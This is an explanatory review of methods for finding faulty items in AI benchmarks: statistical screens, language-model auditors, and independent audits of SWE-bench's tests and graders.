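A question that only weak models fail is probably just difficult, but if the strongest models fail it and the weakest pass, a faulty answer key or grader is a more likely explanation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the study that Stanford AI Lab summarises, uses this idea to screen for faulty items. The method starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 means the model got the item right and 0 means it did not.

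Here is a made-up matrix of five models and four items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −0.76 | |

The models that pass item 4 average 1.5 marks in total and those that fail it average 2.7, so passing it correlates negatively with the total. An auditor would therefore read item 4 first. Suppose its answer key is wrong, and D and E happened to match it while A, B and C answered correctly. Correcting the key changes the totals to 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, which doubles the gap between the best and worst models and breaks the tie between C and D.

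Truong and colleagues use three statistics of this kind:

- The item–total correlation is the one in the table.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares an item with each of the other items. It treats each right or wrong answer as a continuous quantity that has or hasn't passed a threshold, and estimates how closely those hidden quantities move together.
- The scalability coefficient adds up an item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance alone would produce.

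All three should be positive for a sound item, provided that the benchmark measures a single ability. Truong and colleagues derive this from the common practice of reporting one average score. If that average contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then the chance that model i gets item j right must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

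Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer each item correctly, so results on any two items should not be negatively correlated across models.

Benchmarks often test more than one skill, so a sound item can have a negative correlation. If most of a test is algebra and one item is about geometry, models that are good at algebra and bad at geometry will make the geometry item look faulty. Truong and colleagues show that correlations stay positive, to a first approximation, if every skill only helps and models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. When these conditions don't hold, the screen will flag some sound items for being unusual.

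The researchers applied the screen to nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, using the records of 40 to 91 models on the HELM leaderboard, and had people review the 50 most suspicious items in each. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions, a native speaker for a Thai exam and a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment. An AIR-Bench author reviewed the items from that safety benchmark. For questions from five MMLU subjects, reviewers needed only public sources such as Wikipedia. In the best of the nine results, reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flagged items as faulty, which gives the paper's headline precision of 84%.

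One AIR-Bench item can give weak models higher scores than stronger ones. The prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. It tests whether the model will write a negative stereotype, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. In one question from the Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

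For GSM8K, the 84% precision should be compared with the roughly 30% expected from flagging questions at random. Truong and colleagues had people check the first 100 questions without using the statistics, and about 30 were invalid. Of these, 28 had grading faults. HELM's grader took the last number in the response as the answer, and it accepted $7 for a shopping bill but rejected $7.00. The study does not report a similar baseline for the other eight benchmarks.

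The same grader probably explains the study's most striking result, that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from third lowest on GSM8K to second best after revision. The paper attributes this to invalid questions, about 5% of the benchmark, although the annotations it uses mark 88 of 997 questions (nearly 9%) as invalid. Neither share is large enough to explain the change, because a model that got almost every valid question right and every invalid one wrong would still score about 91%, which is unlikely to be third from the bottom of 90 models. If the ranking covers all 90, much of DeepSeek-R1's low score must have come from how it wrote its answers.

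Using the statistics, the reviewers found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed, though some may be grading faults, which the earlier study was not looking for. No single statistic flagged every known bad question. The method also needs a large and varied set of models, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

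### Language models that compare the parts of a task

Statistics can flag a suspicious item but can't show what is wrong with it, so Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the answer key and several models' answers, and asked whether the item was valid. They report 98% precision on the 100 GSM8K questions. Because 30 of those questions were invalid, 98% precision is arithmetically impossible (29 out of 30 is 97%), so the figure may mean that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right. Either way, the result is far better than Gema and colleagues got on MMLU with 2024 models, though spotting that "$7.00" equals "$7" is easier than checking a virology answer.

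Benchmarks for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, have more parts that can disagree. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built a tool called BenchGuard that gives a language model four of them at once:

- the instruction, which tells the agent what to do
- the reference solution, a program that the benchmark treats as correct
- the evaluation script, which grades the agent's output
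- the environment, meaning the files, software and settings the agent works with

The model goes through these in a fixed order and reports contradictions, citing the lines that conflict. It must merge two findings if one repair would remove both. The model also estimates each finding's severity and its own confidence in the finding, but nobody has calibrated these estimates.

The BenchGuard researchers ran five models on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had already helped validate. They identified 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a heart-recording file sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 Hz. Another task asked for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet".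 An agent that followed the instruction would fail. The confirmations are strong evidence that the defects are real, but they can't show what share of all defects BenchGuard finds, because all 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit.

BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test. Experts had revised 17 of the 50 tasks in a subset called Verified-50, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. The five models identified 20 of the 24 between them, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. A language model decided which findings matched which issues, and when two other models took its place in turn, the total fell to 19 and 17. The researchers checked every match behind the figure of 20 by hand and found no mistakes.

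Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Phylo, the company that released Verified-50. The paper describes the expert revisions as independent of BenchGuard, and they may have been, but people at one company are likely to share ideas about what counts as a defect. The researchers also refined BenchGuard's list of defect types while auditing these two benchmarks, so it could perform worse on others.

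The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched no known issue. Tu and colleagues sorted these in under an hour. Most were general complaints about grading, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. Only 24 looked like serious contradictions, and these involved just five tasks. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction did not mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert revision had not addressed it. Nobody outside the team has confirmed the faults in these five tasks. So an audit of this kind can add to an expert review, but a person has to read about 50 unmatched findings for every new fault that looks serious.

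The ScienceAgentBench team later fixed the issues that BenchGuard had flagged. In the settings that Tu and colleagues list, scores changed by two points or less, and most rose. The score in one setting fell by 1.9 points, which suggests that the old version had given some undeserved credit.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used language models on a much larger scale. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), is an agent that downloads a benchmark, then opens and searches each task's files with ordinary command-line tools. In its basic mode it reads only the task, and in a second mode it also reads records of agents attempting the task. Wang and colleagues ran the basic mode, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

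In ABA, the auditor judges severity by imagining giving the prompt alone to five experienced developers in the field and considering whether most of them would produce something the tests accept. The problem is minor if they could do so with some deliberate work, and major if no amount of expertise would help. By this standard, 25.7% of the tasks had a major problem, and another 15.1% had only minor ones. The rate of major problems was lowest in mathematics (13%) and coding (14%), and highest in medicine and safety (both about 42%).

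People checked 56 of the major findings, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. If only 73% of all the major findings were correct, about 19% of the tasks would have a major problem rather than 25.7%. But the 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in medicine or safety, so nobody has validated ABA in the two fields where it reports the highest error rates. Some of those rates look suspicious. ABA reported a major problem in 195 of 200 tasks from ClinBench, a medical benchmark, and in 197 of 200 from BenchmarkCards, which it counted under safety. In each case, either one fault affects the whole benchmark or ABA relied on a wrong assumption about how people are supposed to use it.

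ABA's results are more believable on better-studied benchmarks. It found major problems in 27% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions it checked, close to the rates from FutureHouse and HLE-Verified, although each group defined a fault differently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, fixed 21 issues on their own initiative, and ABA's second mode had found 14 of them.

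Wang and colleagues also recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Average scores rose by almost ten points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Among the leading SWE-bench Verified entries, removing every flagged task raised scores by about 12 points, and removing only those with major problems raised them by about five. The top three kept their places, but one lower-ranked system rose eight places when all flagged tasks were removed.

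These gains do not by themselves show that the old scores were too low. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and an auditor removes 20, including 12 that the agent failed. The agent has now solved 72 of the remaining 80, so its score rises from 80% to 90%. The score would rise by the same amount if those 12 tasks were fair but difficult. Wang and colleagues point out that ABA also flags tasks that agents pass, so it isn't simply flagging whatever they fail. A stronger test would compare the gain with the effect of removing unflagged tasks of the same difficulty. People agreed with 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, which is better evidence that many of those tasks are faulty.

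### What automated audits cost

| Audit | Computing | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | One classifier per test set | Five workers per flagged item, about 5 seconds each for ImageNet |
| Truong and colleagues | One minute for about 1,000 questions | 50 questions per benchmark |
| Tu and colleagues, BixBench | $14.38 for 50 tasks and five models | Under an hour for unmatched findings |
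| Tu and colleagues, ScienceAgentBench | $22.72 for 102 tasks and five models | Under an hour for unmatched findings |
| Wang and colleagues | About $0.60 per task | A sample of findings only |

The one-minute figure excludes the most expensive step, running dozens of models on every question, because HELM had already done it. Auditors would have to pay for those runs if the benchmark were new or its developers published only total scores.

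BenchGuard costs about 29 cents per task with all five models, or 12 cents with Claude Opus 4.6 alone. ABA costs roughly five times as much as BenchGuard with Opus alone, because its agent takes many steps to explore the files. With the same model on BixBench, ABA found 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard found 13. At these prices, auditing a 500-task benchmark with ABA costs $200 to $400, and the whole survey of 168 benchmarks would have cost about $20,000.

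Checking the results is the larger expense. ABA reported 14,024 major issues, and confirming them all would take a specialist nearly 1,200 hours at five minutes each. The ImageNet workers were so cheap because anyone can recognise most of the objects in a photograph, but the experts, who looked up unfamiliar classes, still took 67 seconds per picture.

### Shared errors and one-sided corrections

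If every model gives the answer in the key, a screen based on failures will never flag the item, even if the key is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this and call their error counts a lower bound. Response-matrix correlations also can't flag an item that every model passes or every model fails, because its column contains a single repeated number and no correlation can be computed for it.

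In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found several faults of this kind by tracing answers to their sources. They audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law or a company's procedures, to particular cases. In DeonticBench, one reference program calculates the tax for a woman who supports her father. It counts the father's $2,000 exemption twice and leaves out her own. The mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct and no model's failure would reveal them. They still matter to anyone who trains a model on the program or uses it as an explanation.

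A review of failures also misses lenient grading, because lenient grading produces passes. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, requires an agent to tell managers how much their equipment costs and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budgets, and the grader gave the replies full marks.

They also found that the scorer for a set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected almost every answer. Repairing it raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Correlations would be of little use in finding this fault because so few answers passed, but anyone who read a few of the rejected answers would see it.

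Reviewing only failures also biases the corrected score upward. For example, a model might answer 90% of 950 sound questions correctly. On another 50 questions with wrong keys, it might give the correct answer 36 times, match the wrong key 10 times and make another mistake 4 times.

| Scoring | Marks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original keys | 855 + 10 = 865 |
| Keys corrected only where the model failed | 855 + 10 + 36 = 901 |
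| All keys corrected | 855 + 36 = 891 |

The original score was 2.6 points too low, and the partly corrected one is a point too high because nobody reviewed the ten wrong answers that matched incorrect keys. Using several models reduces this bias, since one may fail a question that the others passed, but it also gives reviewers more to read. The wrong keys that remain are those that every model in the screen matched, so a later, better model will lose marks for answering those questions correctly.

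### Hard questions and wrong labels

Benchmark builders often use a failure screen for the opposite purpose, to keep the items that models get wrong, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. We can directly measure how many wrong labels this practice collects on ImageNet, because people have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study from Meta, counted the wrong labels that remained after screens of different strictness.

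In the full set, 11.1% of labels were wrong, close to the 9% implied by the experts in the confident-learning study. The share was 28% among images that one ResNet-50 got wrong and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed were the kind a benchmark builder would want, with a single object, the right label, and no classifier naming anything in the picture. Many of the others were correctly labelled but showed several objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels.

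For an auditor, the same numbers show the trade-off between precision and recall. The share of all wrong labels that a screen catches is

recall = share of items flagged × precision / overall error rate

The single ResNet-50 flags about a quarter of the images with a precision of 28% and catches about 63% of the wrong labels. Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail raises the precision to 61%, but it flags only 3.8% of the images and catches about 21% of the wrong labels. An auditor with little time should start with the items that every model fails, but cleaning the whole benchmark requires checking many more.

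The effect on scores depends on how the auditor uses the new labels. On ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model misclassified, accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones added more than ten points to the best score. In a separate test on the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, models were scored against the relabelled classes instead. The best model's score changed by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), and no top-ten model moved more than two places. The two tests use different images and judges, so they aren't strictly comparable. But adding acceptable answers can only raise a score, whereas replacing the old ones also removes the marks models had gained by matching a wrong label.

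ImageNet-A, another benchmark built from a classifier's failures, seems to have avoided the problem. One annotator, who labeled images without seeing the existing labels, judged about 10% of those labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Its builders considered only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which weakens the effect. They also had people review the images that passed the screen and keep only clear pictures of a single object.

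## Independent audits of the SWE-bench coding tests

To audit SWE-bench, researchers have to check whether its hidden tests accept the right programs. Most teams on the SWE-bench leaderboard publish the patches their coding agents wrote, so outside researchers have studied those instead of paying to run dozens of agents themselves.

### How a fixed bug becomes a task

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in four steps:

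1. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept about 11,400 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
2. They split each pull request in two. The changes to test files supplied the hidden tests, and the rest became the reference patch.
3. They restored the code to its state before the fix, added the new tests, and ran the changed test files once without the reference patch and once with it.
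4. They kept the task if everything ran and at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. This left 2,294 tasks.

The two runs also sort the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests, which only the fixed code passes, check whether a new patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which the code passes both before and after the fix, check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both groups.

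Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A fail-to-pass test might check the weekday it returns for 29 February 2024, while the pass-to-pass tests check ordinary dates. A patch that handles 2024 but still crashes in 2028 would pass. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate other people's fixes. Jimenez and colleagues guarded against one form of over-strictness by dropping tasks whose tests use function or class names that first appear in the reference patch.

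Auditors have examined four versions of SWE-bench. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks to choose those for SWE-bench Verified, looking mainly for vague descriptions and over-strict tests, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, a separate and harder collection described in *SWE-Bench Pro*.

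| Version | Tasks | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,294 | Automatic filters |
| Lite | 300 | Self-contained bug fixes from the original set |
| Verified | 500 | Tasks from the original set that passed human review |
| Pro | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Longer tasks from 41 projects, with descriptions that people rewrote |

### Reading one agent's patches

The first of these audits needed almost no computing. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) at York University in Canada examined patches from SWE-agent running on GPT-4, then the best open-source entry on the leaderboard. It was credited with 286 solutions, or 12.47% of the original tasks. The team kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch and the issue, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

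| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solution given in the issue or comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the reference | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference | 15 | 5.98% |

The incorrect, incomplete and misplaced fixes add up to 78 patches, or 31.08%, which passed because the tests were too lenient. Without these and the 82 leaked solutions, 91 patches remain, and the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 3.97%.

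Part of that fall comes from the 35 patches that the researchers dropped when they checked the logs, not from leaks or lenient tests. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which counts those 35 as correct. If the researchers had removed patches only because of lenient tests, 173 of the 251 would remain and the score would be 7.5%.

Judging a patch by reading it is also less reliable than running it. The paper's example of an incorrect fix is a patch to Django, a web framework, that was meant to let programs go through an ordered set backwards. Aleithan and colleagues say the agent's patch reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But going backwards through a Python dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so on that description the two patches should give the same items. The nine patches that changed different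 files from the reference patch are also doubtful cases, since programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

The same agent's results on the smaller sets had similar faults. On Lite, 8 of its 54 passing patches were incorrect or incomplete and 18 had leaked solutions. Excluding these lowered its score from 18% to 9.33%. On Verified, 25 of its 112 passing patches were incorrect or incomplete and 37 had leaked solutions, and excluding them lowered the score from 22.4% to 10%. Human review had therefore not removed either problem from Verified, and reviewers looking for clear descriptions may even have preferred issues that spelled out the fix.

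### Whether a hint in a bug report is a flaw

In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the issue contained the exact code needed for the fix. Real bug reports often include a diagnosis or a suggested fix, and a programmer would waste time by ignoring it. Such tasks belong in a benchmark that measures the ability to resolve issues as they arrive, but they inflate a score meant to show that a model can diagnose the problem itself. Of the 173 SWE-agent patches that the auditors did not blame on lenient tests, 82 were for issues that included a solution, so the choice of what to measure changes the score by almost half. Reporting results separately for issues with and without a solution would serve both purposes.

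It is also unclear whether SWE-agent saw all 82 solutions. Aleithan and colleagues count solutions that appear in the issue or in the discussion, and they state that models receive both. Jimenez and colleagues stored earlier discussion in a separate field and did not use it in their own experiments. If SWE-agent didn't receive that field either, it didn't see some of the 82 solutions. The audit doesn't separate solutions found in the issue from those found in the discussion.

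A single agent's successes are a poor measure of how common leaks are in the benchmark. SWE-agent solved about one task in eight, presumably the easiest ones, and a task that includes its own answer is especially easy. Leaked tasks could therefore make up a third of its successes but a much smaller share of the benchmark. The paper's figures for the smaller sets are ambiguous. The text says a search of every issue found 18 leaks in Lite and 37 in Verified, about 6% and 7% of the tasks, but a table lists the same 18 and 37 among the tasks that the agent solved. If both are right, the agent solved every leaked task and only 13% to 16% of the others. More likely, the researchers counted leaks only among the solved tasks.

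Aleithan and colleagues also worried about contamination, since over 94% of the issues predate the models' training cut-offs. They collected 548 newer tasks without leaked solutions, and SWE-agent correctly solved three of them, or 0.55%. AutoCodeRover, another agent, scored 3.83% on the new tasks, compared with 18.83% on the leaderboard. The true drop is smaller, because the new scores leave out patches that the researchers judged wrong and the leaderboard scores include them. The new set also has no tasks from Django, which supplied 37% of the original benchmark.

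### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

In 2025 two groups tested patches by running them. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran every test file in each project on all 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench itself runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. The researchers ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces, and repeated the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude any that fail at random.

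| Agent | Passing patches | Failed another developer test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Of the passing patches, 7.8% failed the developers' tests, which lowered the scores by 4.5 points on average. This is strong evidence that those patches were faulty, because the developers had already written the tests and the reference patches passed them. The check required only more computing time, not new tests or expert reading.

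Some wrong patches would pass all the developers' tests too. To find them, Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, which has a language model (GPT-4o mini) look for behaviour that differs between an agent's patch and the reference patch:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call the code that either patch changed.
2. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, since developers usually have definite expectations of what these should do.
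3. It shows the language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails.
4. It runs each new test 20 times on each patch and discards those with unreliable results.

In one issue, for example, SymPy rejected ordinary points on a plane when a certain setting was off, because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The reference patch corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which solved the reported problem but also let through points that had imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that created such a point, and only the reference patch rejected it.

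PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers read a sample of 77 of these patches, along with the new tests and the developers' own. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct. They could not decide on the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify the behaviour. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, the user wanted to save figures without an error. When a saved figure was reloaded, the reference patch kept its drawing surface available and CodeStory's patch left it empty, and the issue did not specify which the user wanted.

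Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six solved it for only some valid inputs, three made unnecessary changes that caused harm, and two contained coding mistakes, such as a reference to an error type the file never defined.

The researchers scaled up from the sample, added the 23 patches that failed a developer test but showed no difference in PatchDiff, and estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Counting these patches as correct inflated the scores by about 6.4 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). Accounting for sampling error alone, the share of wrong patches is between roughly 9% and 14%. If every undecided patch were also wrong, it would be about 31%. The three agents rank in the same order under either correction.

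Two thirds of the sample remained undecided, which also casts some doubt on the earlier audit. Aleithan and colleagues had less evidence about how each patch behaved, but they classified every patch as correct or suspicious, with no "uncertain" category.

### Generated tests and a faulty log reader

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, tried to repair the hidden tests so that future patches would be graded more strictly. Their program uses GPT-4o to choose where in a project new tests should go, first by file, then by function, then by line, and to write dozens of candidate tests. If the reference patch and an agent's patch get different results on these tests, two of the researchers read both patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

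A task from the charting library Seaborn required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test used data points with both coordinates missing. One of IBM's agents wrote a patch that removed missing values from each coordinate's list separately, then raised an error if the lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only one coordinate was missing.

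The generated tests showed that 36 tasks had inadequate tests, 23 of them in Lite and 26 in Verified (some tasks are in both). On these tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the grader. After the tests run, a short program extracts each test's name and result from the log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a description such as "Regression for #9362" for a test name. The lists of required tests contained errors like this in 54% of the tasks in both sets, but fixing the lists and the program overturned only 64 passes in Lite and 79 in Verified.

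In the study, the two repairs together exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The 44 Lite agents had about 3,450 passes in total, so roughly 5% were wrong. Correcting the results changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. On Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied for first.

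These changes in rank matter less than they seem to. A score of 55% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of 0.8 points was already weak evidence that Amazon's agent was better. No agent on the Lite table moved more than three places or lost more than eight solved tasks out of 300.

Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task, or at most $1,300 for all 800 tasks in the two sets, and running them took 300 hours on cloud servers. The method works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the reference.

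### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Passing patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent, original set | 31% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, developers' tests | 877 from three agents, Verified | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, with PatchDiff | The same 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | About 3,450 from 44 agents, Lite | About 5% |

Different agents and tasks explain some of this spread, but the methods matter too. The same version of OpenHands appears in both 2025 studies, with the same score of 53.0% on Verified. UTBoost's generated tests and repaired log reader removed six of its solutions, while running the developers' existing tests removed 19. The simpler check was more productive for this agent, but neither method finds everything, and a benchmark could use both.

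*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that about one in five "solved" SWE-bench patches is wrong, which suggests that all the figures from 2025 are too low. The project introduces faults into programs to find out what the tests miss.

The share of unsatisfactory patches is even higher when the standard is whether the project would accept the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, maintainers reviewed patches that had passed on Verified, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. After allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have refused about half. This is better evidence about construct validity than about the tests' error rate. It shows that passing the tests doesn't guarantee usable code, but a maintainer can refuse a working patch because it is hard to read or doesn't suit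 the project. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

All of these audits examined only patches that had passed, so they could only lower the scores. They missed correct patches that overly strict tests had rejected. Audits that review only a model's failures have the opposite bias. A fair estimate of an agent's ability would require checking both its passes and its failures.

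### An audit of SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid several of these problems. They chose public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from start-ups. They excluded trivial changes, so the average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files. At release, the best model solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

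Each task starts from two consecutive saved versions of a project, from before and after a change. People then write a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. The requirements show the model what the tests will check, which is supposed to prevent over-strict grading. Annotators also remove tests that are too broad or irrelevant.

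In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The next day Jonathan Gabor published an audit of 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, which he had done with Anthropic's model Claude. He had already tried the method on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes how he gave Claude each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. He then read the 15 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks rated 3 or below. He considered ten of them faulty, while two were false alarms and three were outside his expertise. For SWE-bench Pro he also had Claude look for tests that were too strict.

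*Every Benchmark is Broken* discloses that Gabor was then a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of audit. That gave him some incentive to find faults, but anyone can check his examples against the public tasks.

Gabor's post calls two different faults the most common. One is lenient testing. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests still supply an address. Gabor guesses that the benchmark's builders collected any change that touched a test file. Deng and colleagues did require at least one test to go from failing to passing, but a test can meet that requirement without checking the new feature. In the NodeBB task, the developers had updated the old tests to match a new way of calling a function, which can be enough to make tests fail on the old code and pass on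 the new code.

Gabor calls the other fault requirements inflation. The requirements often go well beyond what the tests check. One task, from the email service Tutanota, specifies implementation details that are not tested. An agent can ignore such details and still pass. They also reveal parts of the reference patch, which makes the task less like designing a solution. Deng and colleagues had intended the requirements to describe behaviour without prescribing how to achieve it.

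His clearest example is a task whose tests require a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an "is not one of" rule that should apply when a value is absent from a list. One test checks the rule with the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The result should be true, but the test passes only if it is false, so an agent that follows the instructions correctly will fail. Flipt's developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark preserves the earlier version. Running the tests on the reference patch could not expose the problem because the patch and the tests contained the same error.

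A random sample of 100 tasks can support an estimate for all 731 public ones, within limits. Because the sample is a sizeable part of the whole, the usual margin shrinks slightly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here p is the share of sampled tasks with a given fault, n is 100 and N is 731. The margin is widest when p is 50%, at 9.1 percentage points (9.8 without the last term). If Gabor found a fault in half the sampled tasks, the true share would probably be between 41% and 59%. This range doesn't account for mistakes by Claude or Gabor.

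Gabor also argues that SWE-bench Pro is much worse than Verified, but his audit is weaker evidence for this than for Pro having serious faults, because he did not put Verified through the same procedure. *SWE-ABS* offers a more direct comparison. It strengthened the tests for 64.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a rate it describes as comparable to Verified's. The two benchmarks' tests may therefore be about equally lenient.

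A commenter on Gabor's post reported auditing the entire public set and finding that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some had ambiguous descriptions, and others had tests that were too narrow, including some that required exact class names from the reference patch. That would be about 110 to 175 tasks, and an agent that solved all the others would score between 76% and 85%. A check of every task has no sampling error, so the range must come from uncertainty about what counts as unsolvable. The commenter didn't explain how they decided, which makes the comment much weaker evidence than an audit with published verdicts. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

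## OpenAI's audits of the same coding tests

OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench tasks in August 2024, when it made SWE-bench Verified, and again in February and July 2026. It paid panels of engineers, ran one of its models dozens of times on the same tasks, and read another model's reasoning. Few outside auditors can afford work on that scale, so the three reviews give some idea of what the extra resources add to an audit.

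### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was using SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests its models for dangerous abilities. One of these is working autonomously, and a benchmark that rejects correct code underestimates that ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults.

In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was being phased out, and the wording had to match a sentence the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

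To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, each of whom had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled. They reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and, also from 0 to 3, on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could note any other serious problem.

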